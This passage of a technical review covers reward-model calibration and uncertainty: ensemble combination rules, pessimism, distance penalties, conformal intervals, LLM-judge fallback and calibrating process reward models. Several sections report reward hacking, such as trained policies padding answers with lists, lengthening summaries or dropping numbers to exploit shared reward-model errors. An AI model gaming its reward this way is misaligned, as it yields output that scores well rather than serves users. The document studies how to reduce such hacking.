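A reward model that gives every solution the same probability can have an ECE of zero, as in the earlier example with ten solutions. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) describe a weather forecast that predicts a 30% chance of rain in two situations, perhaps in different seasons. It rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other, so the prediction is right on average but wrong in both situations. Similarly, a reward model may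 give a probability of 80% to equal numbers of chat and programming comparisons. If it is right in 95% of the chat comparisons and 65% of the programming ones, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Calculating the ECE separately for each subject would expose both errors, but only if the developer thinks to separate those subjects.

The labels used for testing can also distort measured calibration. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* points out that the standard ECE compares predictions with the majority label. Suppose 62% of annotators prefer A on every pair in a group, and the reward model predicts exactly 62%. The majority label is A every time, so the ECE is 38 points and the model appears underconfident. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead uses the average squared difference between the prediction and the vote share,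 which is zero in this example.

Both measures use only the predicted probability, so neither tests the uncertainty estimate itself. An ensemble could have an excellent ECE even if its members' disagreement were unrelated to its errors, and Gleave and Irving's ensembles came fairly close to that. Checking whether disagreement predicts error requires a test like theirs, with known probabilities or many votes per pair. Calibration is still useful alongside accuracy for measuring a reward model's quality, since Thies and colleagues found that the two correlate strongly but not perfectly across reward models on a popular benchmark.

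### Why the winner's score is too high

A reward model can have no bias overall and still overrate the responses that a developer picks for their high scores. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest score is then the one with the largest error, which is 1.77 on average.

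The same thing happens to intervals. An interval of 1.96 on either side of the score contains the true reward for 95% of all responses, but for far fewer of the winners:

| Equally good responses | Average overrating of the winner | Intervals that contain the winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 90% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 67% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8% |

The winner's interval contains its true reward only if the largest of the N errors lies between −1.96 and 1.96. This has probability 0.975^N − 0.025^N, where the second term is negligible unless N = 1.

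Real differences in quality reduce the effect. If the quality of the 16 responses also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 2.50 above average, and half of that is real. A developer who knew both variances could correct for this by multiplying the score's distance from the average by quality's share of the total variance, a fraction that Gao and colleagues derived. Here the fraction is one half. If all responses are equally good, it is zero, and every score shrinks to the average.

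Selecting responses by score does more damage when some scores are noisier than others, because the noisy ones are more likely to come out too high and be selected. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* gives an example with three responses, in which the worst has by far the least certain score. In 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that ignored the variances did worse than choosing at random in 39% of cases, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took them into account. The simulation used the true variances, so it shows what accurate uncertainty estimates could achieve. A variance estimated from five ensemble members is typically off by 71%, so the benefit would be smaller with such estimates.

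### When the policy moves

The guarantee of conformal prediction holds only for responses from the same source as the held-out ones, and training the policy changes that source. In the earlier example with 99 held-out ratings, intervals of 0.8 to either side of the prediction contained 90% of new ratings. Suppose the policy learns to write responses on which the reward model's errors are twice as large. If the errors are normally distributed, the same intervals contain only 59% of new ratings. The reported width stays at 0.8, so the developer can't see the drop from the output. Methods that vary the width help only if they widen the intervals on the new kind of response.

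In principle, a developer can correct for a known shift by giving more weight to held-out responses that the new policy is more likely to write. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case, because it makes high-scoring responses more probable by a known amount. A response that scores higher than a share u of the old policy's responses becomes N × u^(N−1) times as probable. With N = 16, the highest-scoring responses get a weight of almost 16 and the lower half get almost none. The 99 ratings then give only about as much information as 12 unweighted ones, and with N = 256 they give less than one would. Reinforcement learning can move the policy even further, to responses so improbable at the start that no held-out set would contain them.

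The remaining option is to recalibrate during training, by collecting ratings of the latest policy's responses and calculating a new interval width from them. This is sound in theory, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cui and colleagues' PRMs stayed accurate only when the researchers kept updating them, and retraining reward models on fresh judgements slows overoptimisation. Both results concern the scores, and a reward model could keep ranking responses well while its intervals became too narrow.

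Recalibration also has to be repeated, because the new guarantee covers only the version of the policy that wrote the rated responses and starts to lapse again when training resumes. If the developer also uses best-of-N, people have to rate the responses it selects, because intervals calibrated on the policy's ordinary responses would again be too narrow.

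## Does acting on the uncertainty reduce reward hacking?

Acting on uncertainty reduces reward hacking when the members of an ensemble make different errors, but it doesn't address errors they share. In simulations with artificial labels, lowering the reward of uncertain responses (pessimism) removed most of the overoptimisation. With human labels, the improvement was smaller and came mainly from averaging several different models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report further gains, but most either didn't measure reward hacking or didn't separate the effect of the uncertainty estimate from other changes.

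### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

An ensemble gives each response several scores, but the policy needs a single reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

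The mean isn't pessimistic, because one member that badly overrates a response still raises its reward. Under the second rule, one member that doesn't overrate the response is enough to keep the reward down. Under the third, λ sets how much disagreement between members lowers the reward.

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 3.9, and response B scores of 7, 6, 6, 5 and 1. B has the higher mean (5.0 against 4.0), but A has the higher minimum (3.8 against 1). Either response could be the better one. The model that gave B a score of 1 may be the only one to have detected a serious fault, or it may have scored a good answer too low.

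### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They replace the single reward of a response with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An imagined adversary may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q, but pays b times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

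minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + b × KL(Q ‖ p) ].

The solution takes three steps:

1. The adversary does best with Q ∝ p × exp(−r/b), which moves probability towards low rewards.
2. For this Q, b × KL(Q ‖ p) equals −(average of r under Q) − b × log E[exp(−r/b)], where E is the average over p.
3. The two averages under Q cancel, which leaves

effective reward = −b × log E[ exp(−r/b) ].

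For an ensemble, E is the average over the members. With b = 1, the adversary puts 97% of the weight on the member that gave response B a score of 1. This lowers the average to 1.15 but adds a penalty of 1.43, so B's effective reward is 2.58. With b = 5, the penalty for the same shift in weight is five times as large, so the adversary gives that member only 40% of the weight, and the effective reward is 4.49.

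As b grows, the adversary can afford less and less, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, changing the distribution becomes free and the effective reward approaches the lowest score. In between, the formula expands to

mean − variance / (2b) + (average cubed deviation from the mean) / (6b²) − …

The first two terms are the third rule with λ = 1/(2b). Their sum is exact if p is a normal distribution and an approximation otherwise. The table compares the rules on A, B and a third response, C, which all five members score at 6 although its true quality is 2.

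| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Mean − variance/2b, b = 5 | 4.00 | 4.45 | 6.00 |
| Full formula, b = 5 | 4.00 | 4.49 | 6.00 |
| Mean − variance/2b, b = 1 | 3.99 | 2.25 | 6.00 |
| Full formula, b = 1 | 3.99 | 2.58 | 6.00 |
| Mean − variance/2b, b = 0.5 | 3.98 | −0.50 | 6.00 |
| Full formula, b = 0.5 | 3.98 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| Lowest score | 3.80 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

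If only A and B are compared, the variance rule switches from A to B at b = 2.7. C wins under every rule and for every b because its members agree, which leaves nothing to penalise.

At b = 0.5, the variance rule gives B a reward of −0.50, which is lower than any ensemble member's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members' scores could produce so low a value. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because three to ten scores are too few to estimate the later terms of the expansion usefully, and the full formula is very sensitive to any single low score when b is small.

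They also suggest setting b equal to β, the weight of the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune λ. This may not work in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in some runs, which would make λ 50, but they got their best results in best-of-N sampling with λ = 0.5. At λ = 50, response B would have a reward of −270, and even A, on which the members nearly agree, would drop from 4.0 to 2.75. Hahami and colleagues allow b to be another multiple of β, but then the developer has to tune the multiple instead. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test the suggestion experimentally.

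Their derivation also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify pessimism. Dropping the adversary and averaging over the possible rewards in the exact solution for the best policy gives +b × log E[exp(r/b)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At b = 1, B would score 6.02. Pessimism therefore depends on assuming that something works against the reward model. That is a fair assumption in reward hacking, since optimisation selects for responses that the reward model overrates.

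### The tests of 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with open models. As the true reward, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five proxy reward models on the same labels. All five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data.

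In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither pessimistic rule led to overoptimisation, whether the labels were clean or noisy (some reversed). The mean rule led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The ensembles still helped with larger proxies or more training data.

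For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which restricted the policy so much that the true reward was lower. In these runs, pessimism allowed the policy to move further from its starting point without harm.

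The set-up favoured ensembles, though, because reversing labels at random doesn't bias the data towards any particular kind of response. Human annotators also share preferences, such as one for confident answers, which every member of an ensemble can learn from the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human comparisons in the same year. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members came from different pretraining runs. In the other, they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. They used two models as substitutes for the true reward. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data.

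Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts, the larger reward model used as a judge preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy in 90% of cases for an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 85.3% for a single reward model. This supports Gleave and Irving's suggested explanation for their null result, that members built on one pretrained model are too alike.

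Pessimism itself added little. Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse than the alternatives overall. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did slightly better than the mean alone only for the smaller reward models on the summaries.

In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining, it happened only for the smallest models. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the larger reward model's scores did, so a judge trained on the same preferences as the proxies probably misses some of their shared errors.

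Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults that survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining:

- A chatbot trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied more from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids mistakes by saying less.

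These are real cases of response C. Every member rewarded the change, so combining their scores didn't help. Members disagreed more about the policy's responses as training went on, so disagreement gave some warning. But an ensemble estimates uncertainty best near the boundary between good and bad responses in its training data. Far from that boundary, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore recommended methods that measure how far a response is from the training data.

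### The same rules on newer models

Both of these studies are dated, with proxy reward models of at most 3 billion parameters. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used the three ensemble rules as baselines for its own reward model, InfoRM, on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged which of two trained policies gave the better answer, and its verdict served as the true reward. The table gives InfoRM's lead on prompts that test helpfulness. The lead is the percentage of comparisons InfoRM won minus the percentage it lost, so a smaller lead means a stronger ensemble.

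| Language model | Lead over mean | Lead over lowest score | Lead over mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.9 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 39.5 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8 | 28.6 | 25.3 |

Taking the lowest score worked best on Llama 2, the three rules performed about equally on Llama 3, and the plain mean was clearly best on Mistral and Qwen2.5. As in the 2023 experiments with human labels, pessimism had no consistent advantage over averaging.

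### Penalising distance instead of disagreement

InfoRM compresses each response into a noisy vector s. The training objective favours vectors that predict the annotators' choices and penalises any other information they retain about the response. This is meant to remove features unrelated to preference, but a feature like length can remain if it predicts the annotators' choices in the training data.

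Miao and colleagues found that the responses GPT-4 classified as reward hacking had vectors far from those of the starting policy's responses. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance,

√( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where μ is the average vector of the starting policy's responses and Σ records how much those vectors vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward, and they prove that the result is a form of pessimism.

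This penalty lowers response C's reward if C's vector is unlike that of any response the starting policy wrote, even if all the reward models agree on C's score. On Llama 2, adding the penalty to InfoRM made little difference on helpfulness prompts, where the policy with the penalty won 28% of comparisons and lost 24%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 39% and lost 16%.

The ordinary KL penalty remains competitive. On harmlessness prompts, a single standard reward model with a KL penalty beat InfoRM without the distance penalty, by 38% to 30% on Qwen2.5 and narrowly on Llama 3. It lost heavily to InfoRM on helpfulness with both models, which suggests that the KL penalty kept the policies safe partly by preventing them from improving. GPT-4 both identified the hacked responses and judged the final policies, so all these findings depend on a single model's assessment of answer quality.

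### Changing what the reward model relies on

The Bayesian non-negative reward model of Duan and colleagues is designed to reduce shared errors in the score itself. Its prior assumptions push the global weights of most factors towards zero, so training can remove nearly all the influence of a factor that often misleads. In an analysis of test pairs, the factors alone would have ranked the wrong response higher in about a quarter of cases, and the global weights corrected the ranking.

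Length is the clearest example. The team used pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for a standard Bradley–Terry model and 0.12 for theirs. An ensemble of standard models would probably have kept most of this bias, because its members learn from the same comparisons.

Duan and colleagues used several substitutes for the true reward. In best-of-N sampling, the substitute was a gold reward model, and they report that the standard model overoptimised and theirs did not. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the same model before training. The trained version won 50% of the comparisons and lost 22%. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred the trained version in 51% of cases and the original in 31%.

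Those comparisons show that reinforcement learning improved the answers, but a standard reward model might have done so too. On standard benchmarks, accuracy rose from 73% to 78% for following instructions and fell from 77% to 75% for everyday reasoning. The improvement in length bias seems to come from the preference for few factors, and the experiments don't show how much the uncertainty estimates contributed.

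### Charging more for uncertain changes

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and use its variance to scale the KL penalty. With the method in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the policy maximises the average of

reward − variance × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The objective therefore penalizes making a response more probable more heavily if its reward is uncertain. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward model, the team trained 80 policies with this objective and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty.

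For GPT-2, the training reward came from an ensemble of ten reward models, and a larger reward model built on Llama 3 8B served as the true reward. Training with the variance didn't significantly change the average true reward (0.34, compared with 0.31 without it). But it made the results vary much less between runs, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six combinations, the average didn't change significantly either, and the share of worse policies fell by 5 to 29 percentage points.

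The six other tests are weak evidence on reward hacking. A language model gave each text a range of scores for aesthetic value. The training reward was a random draw from this range and the true reward was its midpoint, so the errors averaged zero and the policy had no systematic mistake to exploit. A range 20 points wide also has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty for moving away from the starting model 33 times its usual size. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from policies that stayed closer to the starting model. The advantage also shrank when the judge had to use a narrower scale, on which the variances differed less between responses.

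### Reweighting a group of responses

Pan and colleagues designed their conformal intervals for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. One overrated response can therefore distort the advantages of the whole group. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66.

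Their method, UARM, converts the width of each response's interval into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and what remains is the signal variance. The new advantage is

[ signal / (signal + noise of this response) ] × (reward − group mean) / √signal.

The group's rewards in the example have a variance of 44. Suppose the bad answer has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 4 each. The average noise variance is then 28, which leaves a signal variance of 16. The bad answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.38 because its weight is only 16/116. But the good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.20, so training still makes it less probable. This happens because the group mean still includes the bad answer's inflated score at full weight. A weighted mean would address this.

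The conversion from interval width to noise also appears to overstate the noise. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance.

The UARM experiments cover only the intervals. The team used held-out ratings from three datasets as the true reward and checked how well the reward model predicted them for the half of the responses it was most certain about. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, UARM's predictions explained 54% of the variation in that half. The best competing methods reached 53%, an ordinary ensemble 40%, and a reward model tested on a random half 36%. UARM also came first on the other two datasets. This shows that its intervals help identify reliable scores on familiar data. The paper reports no policy trained with UARM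 and leaves such tests to future work, although the abstract also says that UARM reduces reward hacking.

### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic rule lowers the reward of unusual responses, whether they are good or bad. Suppose the five members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 for a familiar answer and 2 for an unusual one. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. Taking the lowest score then lowers the familiar answer's reward by 0.3 points on average and the unusual one's by 2.3, so the unusual answer's mean score has to be about 2 points higher for it to win. With the variance rule at b = 1, the penalties are 0.03 and 2 points. This penalty grows with the square of the standard deviation, so an answer with a standard deviation of 4 would have a penalty of 8 points.

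Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the lowest score is so conservative that it can reduce performance. According to Hahami and colleagues, this rule suits a reward model that could be wrong by any amount, but it discards all the information in the other scores. A larger ensemble makes the rule more conservative, because the lowest of many scores tends to be further below the mean.

Penalising distance has the same drawback. A starting policy seldom writes an excellent answer to a hard question, so such an answer may be as much of an outlier as a hacked one. Miao and colleagues report that most ordinary responses stayed close to the starting policy's after training, but the best answers are rare and may not follow this pattern.

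Pessimism can also preserve the reward model's uncertainty. A policy that avoids responses with uncertain rewards produces fewer of them, so annotators see fewer when the developer collects new labels, and the reward model learns little about their quality.

### Asking a stronger judge

A developer can also use more computation to make an uncertain reward more accurate, instead of lowering it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much slower reasoning model that acts as the judge. The fast model takes both responses as input and predicts the gap in reward directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant in separate scores. Like the Bayesian linear head, it measures epistemic uncertainty by how far a pair lies from the training pairs. If this uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the judge decides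 the pair. Uncertainty from disagreement between people doesn't count towards the threshold, because a stronger judge couldn't resolve it.

The team trained the fast model on fewer than 7,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the wrong response often has the more appealing style. They used the benchmarks' own labels as the true reward. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

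| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 43% of the pairs to the judge gave most of the benefit of sending them all, and took 609 seconds instead of 1,113. Sending none took 107 seconds. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that the uncertain pairs were harder.

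This is some of the best evidence that an uncertainty estimate is useful, because the random control shows that the fast model's errors are concentrated where its uncertainty is high, even on benchmarks unlike its training data.

Xu and colleagues then used the system in reinforcement learning, with four responses per prompt. Without the judge, the policy's win rate was 28.1% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests with answers graded by a language model. The win rate rose to 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it decided about as many pairs chosen at random. These differences may be due to chance, because the win rate fell to 26.5% when the judge decided 6% of pairs at random, and a few verdicts from a better judge should hardly do harm. The team didn't track whether the training reward and the quality of the answers diverged, so the experiment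 doesn't directly test reward hacking.

The method relies heavily on the judge. A tie counts as a reward gap of zero, but any other verdict becomes a near-certain preference, so if the judge picks the wrong response, the result is a large gap in the wrong direction. If the judge has systematic faults, a policy can learn to exploit them too, as happened in the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues.

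### Dropping cases and choosing what to label

Dropping uncertain cases takes less work than asking a judge. If a developer ignores every response whose scores have a standard deviation above 2, B no longer affects training, while A and C still do. Unlike a pessimistic rule, this doesn't push the policy away from B. UARM does something similar gradually, reducing a response's weight toward zero as its interval widens. Dropping is easier to justify when a system is answering questions than during training. Uesato and colleagues' system made far fewer mistakes when it declined to answer the problems it was least sure of. In training, the uncertain responses are likely to come from the hardest prompts, and a policy that never gets feedback on those prompts can't improve on them.

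More labels can reduce the uncertainty itself. A reliable label on B would show which were right, the four members that scored it highly or the one that didn't. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data or sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. In earlier experiments, using uncertainty to choose which examples to label helped in ActPRM but not in Gleave and Irving's work.

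An optimistic estimate is better for choosing which responses to label, even though a pessimistic one is better for setting rewards. A label is most valuable on a response that might be very good, because the policy will move towards that response if its high score is right and exploit it if the score is wrong. The optimistic formula ranks responses in roughly this way. At b = 1 it gives B 6.02 and A 4.01, so annotators would label B first, although the pessimistic formula would keep the policy away from it.

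A developer who selected cases by disagreement would miss C, because all five members give it the same score. To find such errors, the developer has to label some high-scoring responses whether or not the reward model is uncertain about them.

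## How can the score of a single reasoning step be calibrated?

A developer can calibrate step scores by sampling continuations from each of many partial solutions and fine-tuning the process reward model (PRM) to predict the share that reach the right answer. On mathematics problems, this has removed much of the PRMs' overconfidence, but the practical gains have been smaller. Calibrated scores have mostly saved computation, and methods that also estimate how reliable each score is have raised best-of-16 accuracy by one to three percentage points.

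All but one of these methods apply to the success probability. A developer can estimate this probability as precisely as they like by sampling more continuations, which isn't possible for the quality of an essay.

### Two sources of error

A PRM trained on rollouts learns how often one particular policy succeeds. If another policy uses the scores, they can be wrong even when the PRM has learned its labels perfectly. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a step score accordingly. Let r be the score, q₁ the success probability of the policy that produced the labels, and q₂ that of the policy now in use. Then

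r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose the PRM scores a prefix 0.9, the labelling policy succeeds from that prefix 80% of the time, and the policy in use succeeds 30% of the time. The PRM's training accounts for 0.1 of the total error of 0.6, and the change of policy accounts for the other 0.5. More labels from the labelling policy could remove only the 0.1. Qiao and colleagues call the two parts "PRM uncertainty" and "policy uncertainty", although the second is not random. A developer can measure it by sampling from the policy in use.

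They examined each part separately, using a PRM for problems that include images. With the labelling policy unchanged, the PRM's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger on a set of geometry problems left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations instead, the PRM overrated prefixes on average, even for familiar problems, and the bias was larger on an unfamiliar set.

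The input to a process reward model (PRM) contains the problem and the steps so far but not the policy that will continue them, so the PRM gives the same score whichever policy continues. If one policy succeeds 80% of the time from a given step and another succeeds 30% of the time, any score is off by at least 0.25 for one of them.

### Calibrating on the policy's own continuations

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, calibrate a finished PRM separately for each policy:

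1. The policy writes eight solutions to each of 500 training problems from MATH.
2. From every prefix of every solution, the policy writes eight continuations, and the team records the share that reach the correct answer.
3. A new output layer replaces the PRM's single score with three numbers, meant to be the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. At first all three equal the old score.
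4. Quantile regression adjusts this layer and a small LoRA adapter until the three numbers fit the recorded shares.

The 50% quantile is the calibrated score. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, which the true success probability should exceed nine times out of ten. Collecting the data is the most compute-intensive part, requiring 640,000 continuations per policy for solutions of 20 steps.

Park and colleagues tested the calibrated PRM on 500 held-out MATH problems (MATH500) and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition. The calibration used no AIME problems. They computed the Brier score against the share of successful continuations instead of a single outcome, so a perfect PRM would score close to zero, with noise from the eight continuations adding at most 0.03. The table gives Brier scores for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after calibration.

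| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 |

For R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the Brier score on AIME fell from 0.414 to 0.069. Some of the other figures are less impressive. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems per attempt, so a PRM that scored every prefix zero would also have a Brier score of about 0.004 or less. On MATH500, the gains for the stronger policies were small, and a version of the ECE that gives every group of predictions equal weight rose for two of the six policies.

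Part of the original overconfidence comes from reading a correctness score as a success probability. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained to predict whether steps are correct, but a weak policy can have little chance of solving an AIME problem even after a correct first step. Park and colleagues find the overestimation unsurprising, since the success probability depends on the policy and the PRM has no information about the policy.

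### Why simpler corrections fail on unfamiliar problems

The standard way to calibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the difference between its two raw outputs ("good" and "bad") by a constant T before turning the result into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. As T grows, the score approaches 0.5 but never falls below it, so no temperature can turn a score of 0.9 into a success probability of 0.3.

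Two other common methods don't have this limit. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of calibration examples that had similar scores, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to success rates. But both still give the same correction to every prefix with the same score. If prefixes with a score of 0.9 succeed 75% of the time on MATH and 10% of the time on AIME, a correction fitted on MATH turns 0.9 into 0.75 on AIME too.

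Park and colleagues found that all three methods could help when a PRM overrated nearly everything, as it did with the weakest policy, but typically failed on AIME. Their fine-tuned PRM did better because its correction depends on the text as well as the old score. It can give a hard problem a lower estimate than an easy one even if their steps look equally sound.

The quantiles describe the recorded shares of successful continuations rather than the true success probabilities, which can make the cautious estimate lower than intended. Suppose a policy succeeds exactly half the time from every prefix of a certain kind. By chance, two or fewer of the eight continuations succeed in 14% of cases, so the 10% quantile of the shares is 0.25 even though the success probability is always 0.5. Sampling more continuations per prefix would narrow this gap but require proportionally more compute.

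### Ranking does not need calibration

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. Park and colleagues note that any transformation that preserves this order therefore leaves the choice unchanged.

This applies to the final score of a solution, but transforming the step scores can still change the ranking when a developer averages them. For example, if one solution has steps scored 0.9 and 0.5 and another has two steps scored 0.72, the averages are 0.70 and 0.72, so the second ranks higher. Squaring every step score keeps the steps in the same order, but the averages become 0.53 and 0.52, so the first ranks higher. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score avoids this problem.

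Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. Park and colleagues also tested ReasonEval-7B, a PRM whose scores were fairly well calibrated from the start. Using it to select from 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B gave 62.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt. Calibration is necessary when a developer compares a score with a fixed number, for example to decide whether to abandon a line of reasoning or answer "I don't know". It also matters for deciding how many solutions to sample.

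### How many solutions to sample

If attempts succeed independently with probability p, then for a chance of at least C that one of them is right, the policy needs

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, this gives:

| Success probability | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 90 |

Suppose the PRM gives a problem 0.9 when the true probability is 0.3. The policy then makes two attempts instead of 13 and has a 1 − 0.7², or 51%, chance of getting at least one right. The opposite mistake wastes 11 attempts but loses no answers. Park and colleagues therefore put the 10% quantile into the formula. They prove that with C = 0.99, if the quantile is no higher than the true probability for 90% of problems, the attempts include a correct answer with a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.9, about 89%. The proof assumes that there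 is no upper limit on attempts and that new problems resemble the calibration problems, but AIME problems don't. To pick an answer from the attempts, which is a separate task, they use the PRM's original scores.

In their experiments the PRM scored each problem before the policy had written anything, and the formula set the number of attempts up to a limit of 64. Without calibration the method was useless. The PRM gave nearly every MATH500 problem a score so high that the policy made about one attempt, and accuracy stayed at the level of a single attempt. With calibration, the results were as follows:

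| Policy | Problems | One attempt | 64 attempts | Adaptive | Share of the 64 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
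| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the adaptive method saved between a third and three quarters of the attempts and lowered accuracy by about two points at most. On AIME, it saved almost no attempts. The changes in accuracy there are probably noise, since leaving out 4% of the attempts can hardly lower R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy by almost nine points. Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points, and the figures for 64 attempts seem to come from a single run, whereas the adaptive figures average 100 trials.

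The formula also allocates the most attempts to the problems where each attempt is least likely to succeed. At a success probability of 0.01, 64 attempts have only a 47% chance of including a correct answer, and the PRM must still select it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hardest problems the maximum number of attempts is optimistic and that a system could instead pass those problems to a stronger model.

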